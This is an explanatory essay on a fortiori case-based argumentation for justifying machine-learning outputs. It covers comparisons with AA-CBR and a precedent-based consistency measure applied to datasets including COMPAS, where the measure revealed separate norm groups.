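Every binding precedent therefore justifies the focus case, and some precedents that do not bind it may justify it too. A more general justification relation can also use Y's own values, which solves the problem with the age gap. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that, for any given compensation rule, the proponent has a winning strategy starting from Y exactly when Y justifies X. An explanation is then a best precedent that justifies the output, and one can compute it without the argument game. Once the compensation rule is specified, the dispute adds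 no further reasons, though it may still be a good way to present the existing ones.

### Justifying an output and revealing its cause

AF-CBA does not show how the machine reached its output. Suppose two programs trained on the same data both rate the 25-year-old as high risk, one using only prior offences and the other using only the missing diploma. AF-CBA gives the same explanation for both, so the explanation will not reveal whether the second program is relying on a bad reason.

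Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that "the explanation can fully deviate from the way the prediction model works". Van Woerkom and colleagues warn that a justification is at high risk of becoming a rationalisation unless its inputs are faithful to the black box's actual reasoning, but they give no way to check this. In *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) call such explanations "justifications" and state that they do not explain the model's actual behaviour.

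The argument for AF-CBA is that people need reasons they can contest. The method shows users whether past cases require the output and, if not, what they would have to assume for it to follow. Someone who rejects those assumptions has grounds to criticise the decision. Comparing the case with precedents also helps explain why the person received this outcome rather than the other one. That is harder with methods such as LIME, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

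Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who favours interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, objects more generally to explaining black boxes. She argues that a second model built to explain a black box must be less accurate than the black box, since otherwise it could replace it, and so may lead users away from correct predictions. Prakken and Ratsma reply that AF-CBA makes no predictions of its own and only constructs arguments for the prediction it is given. This answers the objection as stated but creates the opposite risk, that a user will trust a wrong prediction because the program has found an argument for it.

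How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A judge who must give legal grounds for a decision can use a good argument from precedent even if the program reached its output in another way. An auditor checking whether the program discriminates needs to know what influenced the output, and AF-CBA cannot show that.

When AA-CBR, a rival method that Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Francesca Toni introduced in 2016, makes the prediction itself, its explanation gives the actual reason for that prediction. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) describes it as a machine-learning approach that builds a network of arguments from the training data. The method starts from a default outcome and treats more specific cases as exceptions to less specific ones. Suppose the default is to grant a loan. A past refusal for someone with a limited credit history is an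 exception to the default, and a past approval for someone with a limited history and a stable job is an exception to that refusal. A new applicant with both features gets the loan because of this chain of exceptions.

Prakken and Ratsma drew on this work but criticised the version of AA-CBR they compared with AF-CBA. Its features are only present or absent and do not favour an outcome, so it misses some a fortiori arguments. If an earlier applicant received a loan despite both a limited credit history and unpaid debts, AF-CBA can cite that case in favour of an otherwise similar applicant who has no debts. AA-CBR treats the earlier case as irrelevant because it has a feature that the new one lacks. AF-CBA can make the a fortiori argument only if someone knows which outcome each feature favours.

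### Conflicting precedents and missing knowledge

Joeri Peters, Floris Bex and Prakken have worked on AF-CBA's practical weaknesses at Utrecht and the Dutch police. One is that real case bases contain conflicts, because annotators make mistakes, judges disagree, and the recorded features may leave out something that influenced a decision. Peters and colleagues argue that deleting cases to make the case base consistent makes the method less transparent and its justifications less convincing.

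Their alternative, first proposed in *Justifications derived from inconsistent case bases using authoritativeness* (2022), gives each precedent a score between 0 and 1 for how well the rest of the case base supports it. For example, a customer who stayed is a better precedent if an identical customer also stayed than if that customer left. AF-CBA then uses this score when it selects a precedent. In effect, the claim becomes that cases like this usually, rather than always, get this outcome. Peters and colleagues report that this helps AF-CBA without making its explanations worse. *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) instead develops argument-based explanations for a version of Horty's reason model that allows conflicting precedents.

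Outsiders often cannot obtain the training data, so Peters and colleagues used the model's earlier predictions as the case base instead. These precedents may include the model's mistakes. An explanation based on them can show that a new output fits the model's past behaviour, which is useful for checking equal treatment, but it gives less reason to think that the output is right.

The other weakness is that AF-CBA has no information about which compensations make sense. *Arguments Based on Domain Rules in Prediction Justifications* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2024) lets experts supply rules that specify them. Its example is a classifier that labels violent incidents as terrorism or not. More casualties point towards terrorism, while a sophisticated weapon points away from it. Suppose the precedent is a terrorist attack with five casualties and a simple weapon, and the focus case has ten casualties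 and a sophisticated weapon. A rule must support the proponent's claim that the extra casualties compensate for the sophisticated weapon, and the rule may have conditions, such as a minimum of four casualties. Other rules can combine features, for example by adding the dead and wounded.

This gives the user something more definite to dispute, since an expert can challenge the threshold or point to an exception. But it brings back part of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because someone has to write the rules. Peters and colleagues still describe the empty compensation as a way to guarantee that every prediction has a justification. If designers keep it, the rules show which wins have a reason behind them, but wins without a reason remain possible.

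Odekerken's police tool for spotting fraudulent web shops is designed for cases where some of the relevant facts about a shop may still be unknown, whereas AF-CBA is used to defend an output that a machine has already produced from a complete description.

### Tests with users

Prakken wrote in 2020 that the ultimate test of AF-CBA was whether it helped people understand or criticise a machine's outputs. Prakken and Ratsma did no experiments with users, and van Woerkom and colleagues reported only proofs and calculations. It is unclear whether anyone has tested the method on users since.

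A mushroom explanation compares two specimens on 21 features, which is a lot to read, and Prakken and Ratsma say research is needed on showing fewer. They also cite a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues suggesting that people may see decisions as less just when the explanation is based on cases. Prakken and Ratsma suggest this may be because people understand such explanations better. If so, a lower rating could be a good sign, but the study did not test understanding.

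The original plan for the PhD project was a two-way dialogue, but AF-CBA generates both sides of the dispute and the user reads the result. Prakken and Ratsma proposed letting users add their own knowledge and values during the exchange, but left it to future research whether this is realistic.

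## Testing whether a system's decisions are consistent

When the case base consists of a system's own past decisions, one can count how often they conflict. In the thesis, van Woerkom proposes this count as a measure of how fairly the system decides. Computing it requires the system's inputs and outputs and a view on which outcome each feature favours, but not access to the system's inner workings or knowledge of whether its predictions came true.

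### Counting conflicts

A decision is inconsistent if another decision in the case base binds it to the opposite outcome. The consistency of the case base is the share of decisions that escape this:

consistency = 1 − (inconsistent decisions ÷ all decisions)

Suppose a program rates a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no diploma as high risk, but a 19-year-old with four prior offences and no diploma as low risk. Each rating commits the program to giving the other person the same rating. For example, the low rating for the 19-year-old commits it to a low rating for anyone at least as old with no more than four prior offences, including the 20-year-old. Both decisions therefore count as inconsistent, and the measure cannot identify which one was the mistake.

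A single decision can also lower the percentage sharply. Suppose the program rates nine people as high risk, all without diplomas, aged 20 to 40 and with one to five prior offences. Consistency is 100 per cent. If the program then rates a 19-year-old with six prior offences and no diploma as low risk, all ten decisions are inconsistent and the figure drops to zero, although changing that one rating would restore it. A low figure therefore means that many decisions conflict with at least one other, but not necessarily that many are wrong.

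In this example the 19-year-old's case is a landmark, a precedent that no other precedent makes redundant. Van Woerkom, Grossi, Prakken and Verheij introduced landmarks in a 2022 conference paper, which they extended in a 2024 journal article, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning: From Theory to Data*, with more theory, new software and further datasets. They prove that the landmarks alone produce every constraint in a case base, so deleting all the other cases would not change which new cases are bound. There are often few landmarks to inspect, which makes it easier to find the source of a low figure.

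### Feature directions and the Z3 solver

Before counting anything, one has to decide which outcome each feature favours. Prakken and Ratsma used each feature's correlation with the outcome. Van Woerkom and his co-authors instead fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted sum of the features, and use the sign of each weight to determine which outcome the feature favours. For a feature without a natural order, such as race, they give each value its own weight and rank the values by weight.

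They prefer regression partly because it estimates all the weights together, and partly because correlation handles rare categories badly. In the COMPAS data, 28 per cent of Asian defendants reoffended, compared with 40 per cent of white defendants. But correlation ranked white defendants as the group least likely to reoffend and put Asian defendants a little over halfway up. Only 0.4 per cent of the defendants were Asian, and a category that small cannot have a correlation far from zero.

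Their other argument is that regression usually gives higher consistency, with Churn rising from 59.2 to 95.6 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since 6,009 of the 7,010 Churn cases are landmarks under regression, and consistency probably rose largely because the cases now seldom constrain each other.

To do the computation, van Woerkom and his co-authors translate the case base into logic and pass it to Z3, a solver that determines whether any values can make a set of formulas true. The two decisions above become:

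- High risk: age ≤ 20, prior offences ≥ 2, no diploma.
- Low risk: age ≥ 19, prior offences ≤ 4.

The program joins all the high-risk formulas with "or", does the same for the low-risk ones, and uses Z3 to check whether anyone could satisfy both combined formulas. Here, a 20-year-old with three prior offences and no diploma would satisfy both, so the case base is inconsistent. Z3 can also look for a possible case that no precedent covers. The method can handle large case bases; the formulas for the biggest dataset contained about 1.2 million basic conditions.

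### Which data fit the theory

The table gives the results for both ways of choosing directions. The landmark counts are those under regression.

| Dataset | Cases | Landmarks | Consistency (correlation) | Consistency (regression) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Churn | 7,010 | 6,009 | 59.2% | 95.6% |
| Admission | 500 | 90 | 80.2% | 91.2% |
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 23 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
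| Reoffending, age and prior offences only | 1,342 | 12 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Risk ratings made by a simple rule | 907 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 18 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Welfare benefit | 99,988 | 462 | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| Welfare benefit, four features | 32,876 | 5 | 67.3% | 66.0% |

The 8.1 per cent is based on whether people actually reoffended within two years, not on how COMPAS scored them. Two landmarks account for much of the conflict. One is a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences who did not reoffend, and his case conflicts with those of 1,765 people who did. The other is a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences who did reoffend, and her case conflicts with those of 2,296 people who did not. Van Woerkom and his co-authors point out that such conflicts are to be expected, since one person's reoffending sets no precedent for anyone else's behaviour.

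Unlike a real outcome, a judgment of risk can be made by following precedent. To test this, they kept only age and prior offences and replaced the real outcomes with the ratings of a simple published rule. It rates people as high risk if they are 18 to 20, if they are 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if they have more than three at any age. Consistency rose from 4.2 to 100 per cent. The training data for a risk program usually record what people went on to do, so they may make poor precedents for AF-CBA even when the program's own ratings would make good ones.

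The welfare data show a different problem. A fixed rule determines who gets a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be within a certain distance for in-patients but beyond it for out-patients, so greater distance doesn't consistently count for or against eligibility. Correlation and regression both gave distance a weight close to zero but with opposite signs, and that chance difference changed the consistency from 71.1 to 48.5 per cent. A decision maker who applied the rule without error would get the same poor figure. When van Woerkom and his co-authors removed sex, distance and type of patient and simplified the rule to match, consistency was 100 per cent. After Z3 had helped to fill the gaps, 19 landmarks were enough to settle every possible case.

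They interpret consistency both as the degree to which a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can separate the outcomes and as the degree to which the process behind the data respects precedent. The first interpretation is too narrow. Under the simple risk rule, a 24-year-old with three prior offences is low risk and a 68-year-old with four is high risk, so one more offence outweighs 44 years of age. Yet a 20-year-old with none is high risk, so three more offences do not outweigh the four years between 20 and 24. No fixed weighting of age against offences fits all three ratings, but the rule is still fully consistent, because consistency only requires that each feature always count in the same direction.

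### COMPAS's own scores

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) studied the scores themselves in a later paper, *A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset*, and van Woerkom's thesis develops that work further. COMPAS is a commercial program, and its developer, now called Equivant, has not published exactly how it works. In 2016, ProPublica journalists reported that it discriminated by race, using data on people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The developer and several researchers disputed their analysis. The consistency study uses the same data, with additions that Cynthia Rudin and colleagues made from court records, but does not try to settle that dispute.

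COMPAS computes three risk scores, for general reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear in court. It then recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4. In this hierarchy, personal features bear on the risk scores, which bear on the supervision level. The study tests the two steps separately. Because these outputs are numbers, the study uses the version of the theory in which precedents set a range. A score is inconsistent if it falls outside the range that the other cases allow.

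For the first step, the data contained nine inputs to the general score and 13 to the violence score, mostly about criminal history. For the failure-to-appear score, the study used eight inputs as an approximation. The raw scores on all three scales were 0 per cent consistent.

This was surprising because the developer has described the risk scales as regression models. Van Woerkom proves that a case base of decisions by a generalized linear model, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, is always fully consistent. Such a model computes

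score = m(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ),

where the x's are a person's features, the β's are fixed weights and m is a function that preserves order (or always reverses it, in which case one reverses the order of the scores too). Suppose one person is at least as risky as another on every feature. Each term in the sum is then at least as large for the first person, so the total is as well, and m keeps the two in that order. In a small model that van Woerkom fitted to the data, for instance, an unmarried 21-year-old man with three prior offences scores 0.54. An unmarried 18-year-old man with ten has to score at least that, and scores 0.73.

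The proof assumes that the case base contains every input the model uses and that the directions match the signs of the weights. Van Woerkom thinks wrong directions are unlikely, since it is fairly obvious which way a criminal record should count. Rudin and colleagues have argued that COMPAS depends on age in a nonlinear way, but this would help explain the result only if greater age sometimes raised the score, because a score that always falls with age is still consistent.

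Van Woerkom favours the explanation that some inputs are missing from the data. Suppose a 25-year-old woman scores 7 and a 20-year-old man with the same number of prior offences scores 3. This looks like a violation, but it would not be one if she had a serious drug problem and he had a milder one. The developer says the general score uses a drug-problem scale, which the data do not include.

Leaving out an input can lower the measured consistency but not raise it, because the missing input might have distinguished two cases. A high figure from incomplete data is therefore still informative if the directions are right, but a figure of 0 per cent is almost uninformative about COMPAS. Even a high figure would not show that a program is a linear model, since many other models are also consistent.

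### What the supervision levels revealed

The second step avoids most of this problem because the recommended supervision level depends mainly on risk scores that are in the data. Across about 12,000 rows, consistency was 81 per cent with raw risk scores as inputs and 100 per cent with decile scores, which rank a person from 1 to 10 against a comparison population called a norm group.

That increase should be impossible. Van Woerkom proves that grouping the values of inputs into bins, as deciles do, never raises consistency. If two people with different raw scores fall into the same bin, the difference between them vanishes and one case can bind the other more easily. Two defendants from the data show what went wrong (deciles in brackets):

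| Defendant | Failure to appear | General reoffending | Violent reoffending | Supervision level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 21 (3) | 0.14 (7) | −0.95 (9) | 3 |
| Second | 19 (3) | 0.11 (8) | −1.21 (8) | 4 |

The second defendant has lower raw scores than the first on all three scales but a higher supervision level, which is a violation. With deciles there is no violation, because the second defendant's decile for general reoffending is higher. But a lower raw score cannot produce a higher decile if both people are ranked against the same population.

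Van Woerkom and colleagues called this an error in the data. In the thesis, van Woerkom attributed it to the use of several norm groups. Equivant does not publish these groups, but he partly reconstructed them. He linked each pair of assessments whose conversions could not have come from the same norm group, then used a graph-colouring algorithm to sort the assessments into groups that contained no linked pairs. This produced three groups for general reoffending, three for failure to appear and one for violence. Some groups were more than 99.5 per cent male, although the algorithm had no information about sex, so COMPAS probably used separate norms for men.

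The choice of norm group can change how COMPAS labels the same raw score. By the reconstructed cut-offs, a raw score of 0.15 for general reoffending falls in decile 9 ("high") in one large group and decile 7 ("medium") in a mostly male one. Many studies, including ProPublica's, compared deciles across these groups as if they were on one scale. This casts doubt on those comparisons but does not establish whether COMPAS is racially biased.

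### Consistency, fairness and accuracy

Van Woerkom argues that the theory offers "a concrete definition of fairness", because people tend to agree that similar cases deserve similar treatment. He cites a language model that gave a different answer about whether a law applied to someone when only details such as the person's name and religion changed. If the case description omits those details, the two answers conflict and the measure counts them. He concedes that bias is complicated, that fairness has no universal definition and that more research is needed to find out how useful this one is.

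It is inadequate as a complete definition. A program that rates everyone high risk is 100 per cent consistent, since no decision ever binds it to a low rating. The thesis does not discuss this case. A biased program can also pass, for example if it adds two points to the score of everyone from a certain neighbourhood and the case base includes neighbourhood as a feature that favours high risk. Removing the feature may expose the bias, but only where a resident's case is otherwise no worse than that of someone from elsewhere who got a lower score.

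Much of the moral judgment therefore lies in the choice of features and directions. Van Woerkom's discussion of age illustrates this. Age predicts reoffending well, but people cannot control it, and New York prohibits its use in pretrial risk assessments. Whether the measure counts a higher score for a younger person as consistent depends on whether age is one of the chosen features. Taking the directions from the data or from the program does not avoid the problem, because a program that penalised people for something harmless would then help set the standard for judging its own decisions.

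The supervision levels were 100 per cent consistent with the decile scores, yet the second defendant in the table got closer supervision than someone with higher raw scores on every scale. Whether that was unfair depends on whether it is right to rank people against different populations, which the consistency figure does not measure.

Consistency is also distinct from accuracy. A program that correctly predicted every outcome in the reoffending data would be only 8.1 per cent consistent on the features used there. The simple risk rule is fully consistent but predicts some people's outcomes incorrectly. A court that wants both consistency and accuracy has to accept some prediction errors to treat like cases alike, at least until someone records features that explain the exceptions.

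The measure seems more useful for finding decisions that need an explanation than for certifying a system as fair. It led van Woerkom to the norm groups, which earlier studies had overlooked. The 20-year-old in the first example could also use it to point to the 19-year-old's low rating and ask what justified the difference. A feature missing from the file might justify it. If nothing does, the program's operator still has to choose a remedy, because either raising the 19-year-old's rating or lowering the 20-year-old's would restore consistency.
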